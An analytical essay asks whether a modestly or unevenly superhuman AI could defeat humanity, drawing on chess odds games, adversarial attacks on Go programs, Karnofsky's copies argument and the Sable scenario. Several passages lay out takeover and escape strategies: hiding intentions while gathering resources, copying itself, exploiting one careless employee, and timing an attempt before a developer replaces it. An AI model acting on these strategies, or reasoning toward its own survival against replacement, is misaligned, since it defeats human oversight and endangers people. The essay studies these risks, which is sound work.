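Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In one version, the company must observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the company came to announce that it had met this threshold. On November 9, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model hadn't met it, though the company was uncertain. In a financial filing the next day, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". The statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's whole research program. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic meant or how much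 it expects them to speed up its research.

Anthropic may have passed the threshold months earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed it. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of the Risk Report, while the public version said only that it was less than 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

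Anthropic also acknowledged in its filings that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Test scores show how fast research was going when a model was in development, not how fast it is going now. A delay of a few months does little harm if the modest stage lasts ten years, but if the stage lasts six months, most of it could be over before even the developer knows it has begun.

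### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that AI is unlikely to keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond people. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One slow step, such as manufacturing, can hold up all the others, and growth that depends on energy and materials eventually runs short of them. He also argues that ability tends to grow much more slowly than computing power. For example, the ratings of chess programs rose at a fairly constant pace while computing power grew exponentially.

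Mukunda gives a well-known example of ideas becoming harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds, because it implies a very high r. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about twenty times in four decades. An eighteenfold increase in researchers is only a little over four doublings of effort, so each doubling of effort produced nearly five doublings of density, which makes r almost 5 by that measure.

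Research on chips became much harder but still returned several times what was put into it. It didn't cause an explosion because chips couldn't do the research or build the factories. AI software can increasingly do its own research, and a new version doesn't require a new factory. Thorstad's first argument therefore holds only if ideas in AI become harder to find so fast that r falls below 1. The estimate for Stockfish supports this, but the estimate for image recognition contradicts it.

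His argument about slow steps is harder to answer. It applies directly to the large experiments Davidson worries about, and the evidence that might settle the matter is in the redacted parts of METR's assessment.

Thorstad disputes that the growth rate would keep rising over a long period, but a modest lead could become large even if it didn't. Suppose that automation shortens the first doubling of efficiency to a month. At r = 0.7, where each doubling takes longer than the last, the first five would still take only ten months, compared with four months at r = 1.2. Either way, software would become 32 times as efficient within a year. At its current rate of tenfold a year, effective compute takes eighteen months to grow that much. The value of r matters much more for the next five doublings, which would take a little over two months at r = 1.2 and more than three and a half years at r = 0.7.

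## Chess and Go as tests of how much superiority is needed to win

A growing lead in ability matters most once it is large enough to beat opponents who have more people, money and equipment. Nobody can test how large that lead must be in the real world, but people have often tested a similar question in chess. The best chess programs have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, players can handicap them by exact amounts, and every game has a clear result.

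### Ratings and missing pieces

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 50 percent. A lead of 100 points brings 64 percent, and a lead of 400 points brings 91 percent. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, a master has about 2200 points, a player needs 2500 to become a grandmaster, and the best human has had a little over 2850. The program Stockfish 14 has an estimated 3549. The website Lichess has its own ratings, which run well above FIDE's.

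When two chess players of very different strength want an even game, the stronger one can give "odds" by starting without a piece. By the traditional count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A full set, not counting the king, is worth 39 points, or 30 without the queen. Odds games therefore give a rough idea of how much material greater skill can make up for.

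### An amateur with an extra queen

In 2023, the blogger titotal, who had a rating of about 1100, tested how many pieces Stockfish could give up and still win. By the Elo formula, a player with that rating would win about one ordinary game in 1.3 million. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* reports that titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and two out of four when it started without its two bishops. When Stockfish started without a rook, titotal won one game and drew one out of about fifty.

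The extra queen was fairly easy to use. The blogger avoided risks and traded pieces whenever possible, because equal trades make a lead in material count for more. At the start, the blogger had 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30 percent. Once both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, it would be 27 to 18, a lead of 50 percent, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

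The rook helped much less, though by the traditional count it is worth only one point less than two bishops. It starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, so the blogger had to play the opening against Stockfish on practically equal terms. By the time the rook came into play, the blogger had usually lost most of the lead.

The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity's chances against an AGI to an amateur's against a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to discuss such a fight in detail. But an amateur with an extra queen could beat a program far better than any grandmaster. This seemed to show that a modest advantage in resources can outweigh an enormous difference in skill.

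Even in that account, extra material was worth more to stronger players. The blogger titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks an extra knight is worth around 1,000 Elo to an international master (the title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800, and maybe 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. As a child, titotal often lost to a father who played without his queen.

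### Programs that expect mistakes

Stockfish was a poor choice for this test because it assumes that its opponent will always find the best reply. That assumption is sensible in an even game but works badly in a lost one. Suppose a program without its queen can either defend patiently, which wins 5 percent of the time against a typical amateur, or set a trap, which wins against the one amateur in four who overlooks it and loses at once against the rest. The trap is five times as likely to win, but a program that assumes perfect replies will never set it. titotal suspected this and wrote that a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by choosing traps that suit the opponent.

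Volunteers have since built programs that do this, starting from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained it further on games in which an earlier version played without one of its knights against a program that imitates strong human players. The new version learned which positions such players handle badly.

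Two matches at knight odds, against grandmasters with almost identical ratings, show the effect. In March 2024, David Navara beat a general-purpose Leela with six wins, two draws and two losses. In December, Awonder Liang scored one win, seven draws and six losses against the specialized version, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). By the Elo formula, the difference between those scores is worth about 280 points, although two short matches can't give a precise figure.

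A later change to Leela's search shows more precisely what went wrong before. Leela chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, one position (or "node") at a time. Ordinary search mostly visits the replies that turn out best for whoever is to move. The longer it runs, the closer its imagined opponent comes to perfect play, and the more traps it rejects. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) stops the imagined opponent from improving. After the search has visited one of the opponent's positions a set number of times, it freezes the share of visits each reply has received. From then on, it picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, while still looking for the best moves on its own turns.

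Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent.

| Nodes searched per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, searching more eventually made Leela play worse, because the search assumed a different kind of opponent from the one Leela faced. More search kept helping once Leela used search-contempt, which Joshi says was worth about 150 Elo against people online.

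The blogger's experiment therefore measured how well Stockfish plays in a situation nobody built it for. Such a result sets only a lower limit on what skill can do. The same is true of any test of an AI on a task its developers haven't trained it for, including running a shop.

### How large a handicap people need now

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put the program's rating without its queen between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. The blogger who beat Stockfish had a Lichess rating of 1600 in slower games. By the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below the opponent should score about 9 percent, so even if Leela played at only 2000, the result of the blogger's queen-odds games against Stockfish would roughly reverse.

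The same article estimates that each further point of missing material lowers Leela's strength by about 70 Elo. It counts a rook as 4.6 points and a queen as 9, so giving up a queen instead of a rook lowers Leela's strength by about 310 Elo. The blogger's scores against Stockfish, 2 percent at rook odds and 90 percent at queen odds, imply a drop of over 1,000 Elo. Those scores are rough, but the extra material seems to have made about three times as much difference against Stockfish, which chose its moves as if its opponent would play perfectly.

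Kaufman runs the odds bots on his home computers and has published many of their results. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, gives the record of grandmaster Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, at several handicaps with ten minutes per player and three extra seconds per move. Benjamin scored 94 percent when Leela had no queen and 28 percent when it had no rook. When it lacked only a knight, he won 1 game, drew 14 and lost 62, a score of about 10 percent. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, was surprised to lose at rook odds as well as knight odds. Blass (2025), in the same forum thread as the Benjamin figures, discusses the later match between Benjamin and Leela, and Kaufman's replies there add a series of games against Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second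 in the world.

| Leela starts without | Human opponent | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Caruana | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 8.5–0.5 |
| A knight | Nakamura | blitz, a few minutes | 14–2 |
| A knight | Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 3.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 22–9 |
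| Two knights | players in Jerusalem, mostly juniors | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 2.5–2.5 |
| A queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second | 14–20 |
| A queen | Lichess players rated over 3000 at this speed | 1 minute | 363–83 |

*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a December 2025 report from Leela Chess Zero, describes the strictest test of Leela at rook odds. The players competed in person, which ruled out cheating, and for prize money, which gave them a reason to try hard. Leela played up to twelve games at once on a single graphics card, at a few seconds per move. It won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. The people who lost overlooked something in a complicated position and then made more small errors once the game was close, but they rarely made an obvious blunder. Everyone who beat Leela played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured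 by Stockfish, while some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

From these games, Kaufman estimates that a person with plenty of time needs a rating of about 2400 for an even match at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. Very few people are rated that high. At two-knight odds, Leela's performance rating dropped to about 1750, but that figure comes from only five games, three of them against talented children whose ratings were probably below their true strength.

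In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could win a series of at least thirty fast games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Xiong won the prize after nine international masters and several grandmasters had failed, though he lost more games than he won on his first day. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) explains that Leela often blocked the position so that the human couldn't make progress without giving back material. Beating it took more than seventy moves on average.

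Even a weak player can still beat a strong chess engine with a large enough material advantage. One person who had played only about fifteen ordinary games beat Leela after several attempts when Leela started without its bishops and knights. With so few pieces left, Leela could make only a few threats at a time, and the beginner could examine each one. The handicap needed to offset a given lead in skill has grown a lot since 2023.

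### Why time helps the weaker side

Most of Leela's spectacular results come from fast games. Kaufman told Restrepo (2025), another participant in that thread, that nobody had beaten the latest version at knight odds in nearly a thousand one-minute games, though hundreds were against grandmasters. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) doubts that such games prove anything, because players in a hurry easily overlook simple threats. Kaufman accepts that the bots are several hundred Elo weaker when people have more time. He thinks a strong grandmaster with three minutes plays about as well as a 2200-rated player with thirty.

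Benjamin's results give the clearest comparison between short and long games. At knight odds, he scored about 10 percent against Leela with ten minutes on the clock. With an hour plus thirty seconds per move, he won the match with two wins, five draws and one loss. Leela took only a second or two per move at both time controls. By the Elo formula, Benjamin's extra time was worth over 400 points, though eight games is a small sample and he had learned a lot from losing the earlier, faster games.

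Extra thinking time helps the human more than the program because winning from a better position mostly requires avoiding mistakes. Benjamin thought that at knight odds he needed to check that he had overlooked nothing rather than look for the best move, since many moves would win. Suppose a game lasts 70 moves and a single serious mistake loses it. A player who makes such a mistake on 3 percent of moves gets through the game without one only 12 percent of the time (0.97^70). If more thinking cuts the rate to 1 percent, the chance rises to 49 percent. A program that already finds most tactics within a second has fewer mistakes to remove.

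Even before the specialized training, the engine did better against people in faster games. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, put the older version's strength at knight odds at about 2630 in games of five minutes or more and 2700 in slightly faster ones. In games of about a minute, it had won 178, drawn 2 and lost none, a record too one-sided to measure its strength against people. Training has since raised the time limit at which a match is fair, but people still do better with more time.

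### Superhuman Go programs that lost to an amateur

The Leela results show that a more skilled player can win with less material. In Go, people found a way to beat superhuman programs that had no handicap.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker practiced against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how that copy would respond to any move. It learned to win more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. The attacker wasn't good at Go in general, and ordinary amateurs could beat it.

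In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. The attacker let KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, although a reasonably good human player would have seen the danger much earlier.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the trick from the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without computer help. The attack also worked against other Go programs that the attacker had never played, so the flaw wasn't peculiar to KataGo and may come from the way such programs learn. They practice mainly against themselves, and building such rings gives neither side an advantage if neither can exploit them. Bhatia's puzzle model similarly failed on easy boards that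 rarely appeared in its training.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two others. The updated KataGo handled the old attack much better, but a newly trained attacker beat it in 91 percent of games. The second defense was to train KataGo through several rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving, and a new attacker still won 81 percent of games. The third was a program with a different kind of neural network, which lost 78 percent. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring.

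So a program can be far better than every human in nearly all positions and still have a weakness that its developers know about and can't remove. This supports the hope of exploiting the gaps in an uneven superintelligence. But the attackers had advantages that people might not have against a dangerous AI. They could practice against a copy that didn't learn from its defeats, and they lost nothing when an attempt failed. An AI's developer would have copies to practice on, but a government trying to stop an escaped system might not, and the system could change its behavior after the first attack.

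### What carries over from the board

Games can show that skill and resources trade off against each other, and what affects how many extra resources make up for a gap in skill. But the amounts don't carry over to war, because no number of soldiers corresponds to a queen. Human generals have often won while badly outnumbered, so titotal expected that people would need far more than a 30 percent advantage in resources to beat an AI.

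Several features of real conflict probably favor the more capable side. Chess is small enough that skill eventually stops helping, as it does almost at once in tic-tac-toe. The real world offers far more possible actions, including inventions that change what existing resources can do, and people are far from choosing the best ones. Much of the real world is also hidden. A chess player knows that the game has begun and can see every piece, but an AI at a severe disadvantage would have good reason to behave well and gather resources before anyone noticed a conflict. A commenter on the blogger's post argued that catching an AI early is therefore itself a contest of intelligence.

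Real conflict also has no turns. Leela thinks much faster than a person but has to wait for the reply, so an opponent can think for ten minutes without falling behind. Without turns, a faster mind could make many moves in that time. The finding that extra time helps the weaker side therefore applies only to decisions people can postpone, such as whether to give a system access to a bank account, and would be of little use during a cyberattack.

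Other differences favor people. The odds bots have played over a million games, and Kaufman regularly removes openings that lead to losses. An AI that tried to seize power might get only one attempt, against people whose reactions it had never tested. Reading a great deal about how people behave might not replace practice, since Leela started from a model of human play and still improved by playing.

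The rules of these matches also forbid the most obvious defense, which is to use a chess engine. Kaufman would have withheld the $300 from anyone he suspected of this, since an ordinary engine with a queen for a knight should almost always win. In a real conflict, people would be free to use such help. A weaker AI that they controlled, together with most of the world's resources, might be enough to beat a more capable one. But unlike Stockfish, the weaker AI might not stay loyal, and the defense depends on its doing so.

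Humans also supply the electricity and hardware for every AI that exists, and control over these can matter more than skill: Kaufman could end any game by switching off the computer in his home. Chess results don't measure how much this control would help against an AI that can copy itself to another computer or persuade someone to leave the power on.

The number of human players could help either side. Leela won 58 percent of its games at rook odds in Jerusalem. If it had to beat ten such opponents in a row, it would succeed less than once in 200 tries. An AI that has to defeat every army is closer to this case. If Leela only had to beat one of the ten, it would almost never fail, and an AI looking for one careless employee is in that position.

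It also matters who needs to win. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found it fairly easy to get a draw, because Leela usually accepts a repetition of moves when it is far behind. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur who likes to block the position and wait, drew five of fourteen fast games at rook odds. Nakamura, who was trying to win, also drew five of fourteen, and won two. People who only need to keep an AI from taking over may therefore need less skill than people who have to defeat it, and the same may be true of an AI that only needs to avoid being shut down.

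## Whether a modest or uneven superintelligence could defeat humanity

A lead too small to outdo a large company might still be enough to defeat humanity, if the AI had enough copies or was strong in the right fields. Odds games show that skill can make up for missing pieces in chess, and an AI might also be able to build itself an army, which a chess program can't do during a game. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in a 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside why they might want to and asks whether they would succeed if they tried together.

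### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky imagines that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person could do from a computer. Based on a report by Cotra, he assumes that it takes about 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. In a footnote in Cold Takes, he divides the training figure by the running figure:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

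The computing power that trained the system could therefore run 317 million copies for a year. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. The copies wouldn't sleep, so at human speed they would work as many hours as 1.4 billion people with ordinary jobs.

Copies of an AI could earn money to rent more hardware, and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Each might be as skilled as a well-paid scientist or trader, so Karnofsky thinks their economy could grow at least as large as the human one. People would then face an opponent with similar numbers and wealth, even if no copy was smarter than a human.

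The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power given as the central figure in Cotra's report. The date also matters, because an AI built well before 2036 would probably have taken less computing power to train, leaving less to run copies.

| Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copies for one year | For comparison |
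|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million | 6% of the world's working-age population |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million | more than ten times the US armed forces |
| 10^27 | 10^14 | 317,000 | more than Google's entire staff |
| 10^27 | 10^15 | 32,000 | the expert groups in the DeepMind definition of ASI |

In the last row, the argument depends almost entirely on how fast the population could grow, because nobody would expect 32,000 people with laptops to conquer the world. One reader also asked whether a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run any copies. Another answered that investors who had paid for a speculative project would surely pay as much again once it worked, which seems right.

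The bigger gap in the argument is that a large number of AI copies would not necessarily be powerful. Karnofsky assumes the copies would cooperate, but today's agents cooperate badly. A commenter added that even a small difference in goals might set powerful AIs against each other. The reply was that systems developed in similar ways would probably resemble each other more than they resemble people.

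The copies would also start without property or weapons. Karnofsky expects people to supply both, because companies will find it profitable to use AI throughout the economy, perhaps including in robots and military equipment. If people are more careful and run only a few AIs, he argues, most of the world's computers will remain available to any system that escapes.

### A story that begins with a modest lead

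The second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic. Sable starts out only slightly smarter than people. It has a long-term memory much like a human's and performs better the more machines it runs on, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a retelling that leaves out both features. Kraus (2025) writes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Sable escapes from its developer, starts a pandemic, makes itself into a true superintelligence, and covers the Earth with its own power plants.

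Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible story. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone straight to superintelligence. They wrote the longer version partly to show how many options an escaped AI would have.

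A plan is much more likely to succeed if the AI has more than one way past each obstacle. Suppose a plan has to get past five obstacles, with a 70 percent chance at each. It succeeds 17 percent of the time. If there are two independent ways past each obstacle, each with a 70 percent chance of working, and a failed attempt does no harm, the chance at each obstacle rises to 91 percent and the plan succeeds 62 percent of the time. This improvement depends on failures going unnoticed, because if people notice the first failure and respond, the second option may no longer be available.

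Kraus sees the same obstacles as things people could improve, such as security at AI companies and laboratories. He also finds it implausible that the world would be so unprepared. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when the story begins, yet its developer does no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI when things go wrong. The hypothesis was still open when Kraus wrote in December 2025. Alpöge completed his proof with Claude's help in November 2026, but Claude still lost money when it ran small businesses. Sable's abilities seem much more even than Claude's.

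The story also supports the fourth answer less than it first appears to. A modest lead is enough for Sable to escape and do terrible damage, but its lead is no longer modest by the time it takes over the planet. If something stopped it from improving, it would need either the enormous numbers of AIs that Karnofsky describes or a great deal of human help to take over.

In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention screening at DNA laboratories and much stronger cybersecurity as possible preparations, but expect even a massive effort to achieve little against an AI smarter than people. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says of safeguards in general that as they improve, an AI needs greater abilities to undermine human control, and that some AI progress could strengthen them. Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism is plausible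 for a system like Titan, but less plausible for one like Generalist, because an extra obstacle could cancel out its small advantage.

### Who would keep the power on

People run the power plants, repair the grid and make the chips that AI needs. According to AI Impacts, a graphics processor lasts five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, and engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would therefore probably kill itself too. It could learn to make chips and run a grid beforehand, but people would detect that much more easily than a hidden intention. A commenter complained that this argument misses obvious partial solutions because it was made without any effort to see the problems as an AI that badly wanted to solve them would.

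Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep maintaining and copying itself after every human had died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robots, disagree about when this will happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is fifty years.

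Lee has seen robots take longer than expected before, as with sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years ago and still aren't everywhere. A humanoid robot also has to be cheap and easy to repair, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. He suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks still there. Cotra thinks AI limits today's robots more than hardware does, and she expects companies to train AI on factory work because it is profitable.

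Just producing the robots would take years. Cotra believes manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled output every year, they would have made 100 million after about thirteen years and a billion after almost seventeen. That is later than Cotra's median and much earlier than Lee's, and it assumes the robots would be worth making in such numbers. An AI might get by with far fewer, or invent something better than robots.

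A modest AI's dependence on people for physical work is a strong reason to doubt that it could kill everyone and survive, but a much weaker reason to think people would stay in charge. Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could control the world while people still did key physical work, and human rulers have always depended on others to grow their food. Workers could bring down such a ruler by refusing to work, but only if they knew what they were working for and agreed to stop.

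The number of workers an AI needs therefore matters. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If that fell to a few thousand, an AI might manage with people who had joined it willingly or under threat. Lee doubts the number will fall that far while people are needed at all, because someone has to be at each mine and on each telephone pole.

An AI could need human physical labor long after it stops needing human expertise. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human workers before fully autonomous robot factories arrive, because directing workers requires progress only in AI's thinking. Lee also thinks an AI could use cameras and earpieces to run a human society a decade or more before robots could replace the people in it, though he hopes people wouldn't tolerate this.

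In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might need no more help than a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory. To manage with so little help, it would presumably have to design radically new technology that works almost at once. A system only slightly better than the best scientists would need many experiments, and so more people and more time.

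### Attempts that come too early

titotal, the blogger who played Stockfish at odds, expects the first AI that tries to seize power to do it badly. The blogger calls this the "Leeroy Jenkins" principle, after a video of an online game in which one player charges into battle while the others are still planning, and gets the whole team killed.

In a simple simulation, a thousand hostile AIs each estimate how long they need to prepare. They actually need ten years, and their estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The first attack typically comes after about 3.8 years, because the most overconfident AI goes first. With only ten AIs, it comes after about 7.5 years, which is still too early. The blogger expects a failed attack to frighten governments into strict rules and more safety research, which would make the next attempt harder.

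The simulation treats each AI's mistake as independent, but copies of one model aren't independent. If all thousand shared the same error, they would in effect make a single guess, and half the time it would be long enough. The result therefore depends on how many hostile systems are really different from each other, which could be a small number if a few companies build nearly all the strong models. An AI might also refuse to act until it was almost certain to win.

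Still, present models give some support to the idea that faulty systems will act on bad judgment. They overrate work of the same quality as their own, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were wrong about how their test would score them. But developers released several stronger models within months of that incident, which is less encouraging for anyone who relies on warnings. An attack that killed people would presumably get a stronger reaction.

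Karnofsky also expects warning signs but doubts that people could always act on them in time. He notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to win together. A commenter replied that this applies to humans too, who would have an unusually strong common interest in resisting, though their record of solving global problems together is mixed.

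### Whether other AIs would help

Kraus points out that by the time a full superintelligence exists, there could be billions of capable AI agents, many of which might want to stop it. They wouldn't need to share human values perfectly, as long as they were unwilling to join a conspiracy. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about military technology. But if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to work together, he thinks the relevant comparison is between the total strength of AIs and that of humans.

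Sable, the superintelligent AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, has no rivals at its own level. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they say that this made the story easier to write, and that they also expect a real gap between the first such AI and the rest. They argue that two companies could have almost equal AIs and very different results, as small differences can in a nuclear reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones, a hundred neutrons dwindle to 13 after a hundred generations, but if each produces 1.02, they grow to 724. They add that a group of AIs that gained power at humanity's expense would be no better for people than a single one.

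A comment on *No arbitrarily powerful AI could succeed at taking over the world* raises a related objection, that a balance of power is unlikely to stay stable among competitors that can improve dramatically. An ally that is strong enough this month may be too weak next month. Friendly AIs are therefore most useful against a modest superintelligence that improves slowly. If it improves quickly, people would need to enlist the friendly AIs early, while they could still match it.

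### The weakest system that could win

A selection effect is one reason to think that if AI ever defeats humanity, the AI that does it will be only modestly superior to humans. Suppose AI improves in small steps and some system at every level would seize power if it could. Weaker systems would fail or not try, so the first to succeed would be the weakest one able to, and it would take over before any stronger system could. PauseAI's *AI takeover* makes a similar argument, that a takeover can happen only once, so a rational superintelligence will attempt it as soon as it is able.

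An AI "able" to defeat humanity could have a 10 percent chance of success or a 99 percent chance, and a patient system might prefer to wait for better odds. For example, an AI might have a 50 percent chance of success now and a 70 percent chance in a year. If there is a 10 percent risk that its developer replaces it or a rival acts first during that year, waiting gives it a 63 percent chance overall, which is better than acting now. If that risk is 30 percent, waiting gives it only a 49 percent chance, which is slightly worse. Developers currently replace their models every few months, which would give a hostile model a reason to act quickly unless it expected its successor to share its goals.

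If monitoring and security hold back every AI near the human level, the first serious attempt to defeat humanity may instead come from an AI far above that level, which would almost certainly win. The safeguards would then have prevented earlier disasters but not this one, unless people had used the extra time to make AI trustworthy.

A surprise defeat by a modestly superior AI is less likely than either the selection argument or the warning argument suggests alone. Hasty systems would probably fail before one succeeded, and patient systems would no longer be only modestly superior by the time they acted. A surprise could still happen, for example if the AI judged its chances correctly on its first try, or if people explained away earlier failures.

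### Six abilities that would matter most

An uneven AI's average superiority over people is a poor guide to what it could do to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about which combination of abilities, and at what level, would let an AI escape human control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) singles out sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It argues that policy should focus on those three abilities, since an AI could threaten national security even if it couldn't fold clothes. AISafety.info's broader list includes persuasion, strategy and building wealth.

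| Ability | Could excellence in it alone be enough? | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Possibly, because it could produce the other abilities | Too little hardware, slow experiments, or successors with different goals |
| Hacking | For great damage, but probably not for lasting control | People who disconnect machines and work without them |
| Biology | For mass death, but not for ruling | Its own dependence on the people it harmed |
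| Persuasion | Possibly, over years | Exposure, or rivals who persuade people otherwise |
| Long-term planning | Possibly, if others supply the skills | A stronger AI that arrives before the plan is complete |
| Physical production | Only if it already controlled its own supplies | Owners and governments that cut off power and materials |

AI research is the most important of the six. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages. At "adequacy", AIs could make at least some progress in a field without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the field down more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up, as in chess. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy. She expects parity perhaps a couple of years later, with millions of AI researchers instead of thousands of human ones, and supremacy within another year. The resulting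 systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems.

An AI that was brilliant at AI research but mediocre at everything else might soon build successors with the abilities it lacked. But those successors might not share its goals, and if it couldn't guarantee that they would, it would face the same problem as its human developers. If it were also poor at judging work better than its own, as today's models are, it might not notice the difference in goals until it was too late.

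Hacking and biology are better suited to destruction than to control. An AI could threaten destruction to demand obedience, as states do with nuclear weapons, but it would then have to bargain with frightened opponents for years, which takes persuasion and planning. Physical production is better suited to control, and an AI would need it to survive without people, but factories are large, slow to build and easy to find.

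### A scientist that can't plan, and a planner that can't do science

Suppose Savant, the uneven mathematician and programmer, were also decades ahead of people in biology and engineering, but still lost track of projects that last more than a few weeks. It could design a weapon nobody could defend against, but taking power also requires getting supplies, finding allies and responding to what people do next. Savant would probably act too early or forget why it took the previous step. It also might not want power. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* lists a long enough time horizon among the conditions for wanting it. For example, an AI that only cares about fetching coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes longer.

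Savant would be most dangerous under someone else's control. A government or criminal group could supply the plan and would gain decades' worth of scientific advances. Savant's owners might therefore defeat other people even if Savant itself never tried to.

Planner has the reverse profile. It knows about as much science as an average graduate, but it is far better than any politician or executive at judging people, keeping a plan going for ten years and recovering from setbacks. It could earn money, make itself useful, and hire scientists or use other AIs for what it couldn't do, so it wouldn't need to invent anything itself. Some people with no more scientific ability than this have gained control of large countries.

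Planner's main problem would be time. If it took ten years to build up influence, someone might notice, laws might change, or a stronger AI might appear before it finished. It would also depend on helpers, who might start asking questions. But people who noticed would face an opponent that was best at this kind of struggle. Planner seems the more dangerous of the two when acting alone, because it could buy scientific work fairly easily, whereas an AI that handed its planning to someone else would also hand over much of the control.

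Current models are much closer to Savant, but their weakness at long projects may not last. If the 27-hour time horizon that METR reported in November 2026 kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, in about 22 months. But taking over a country is much messier than METR's test tasks, and an AI that fails half the time might not get another try.

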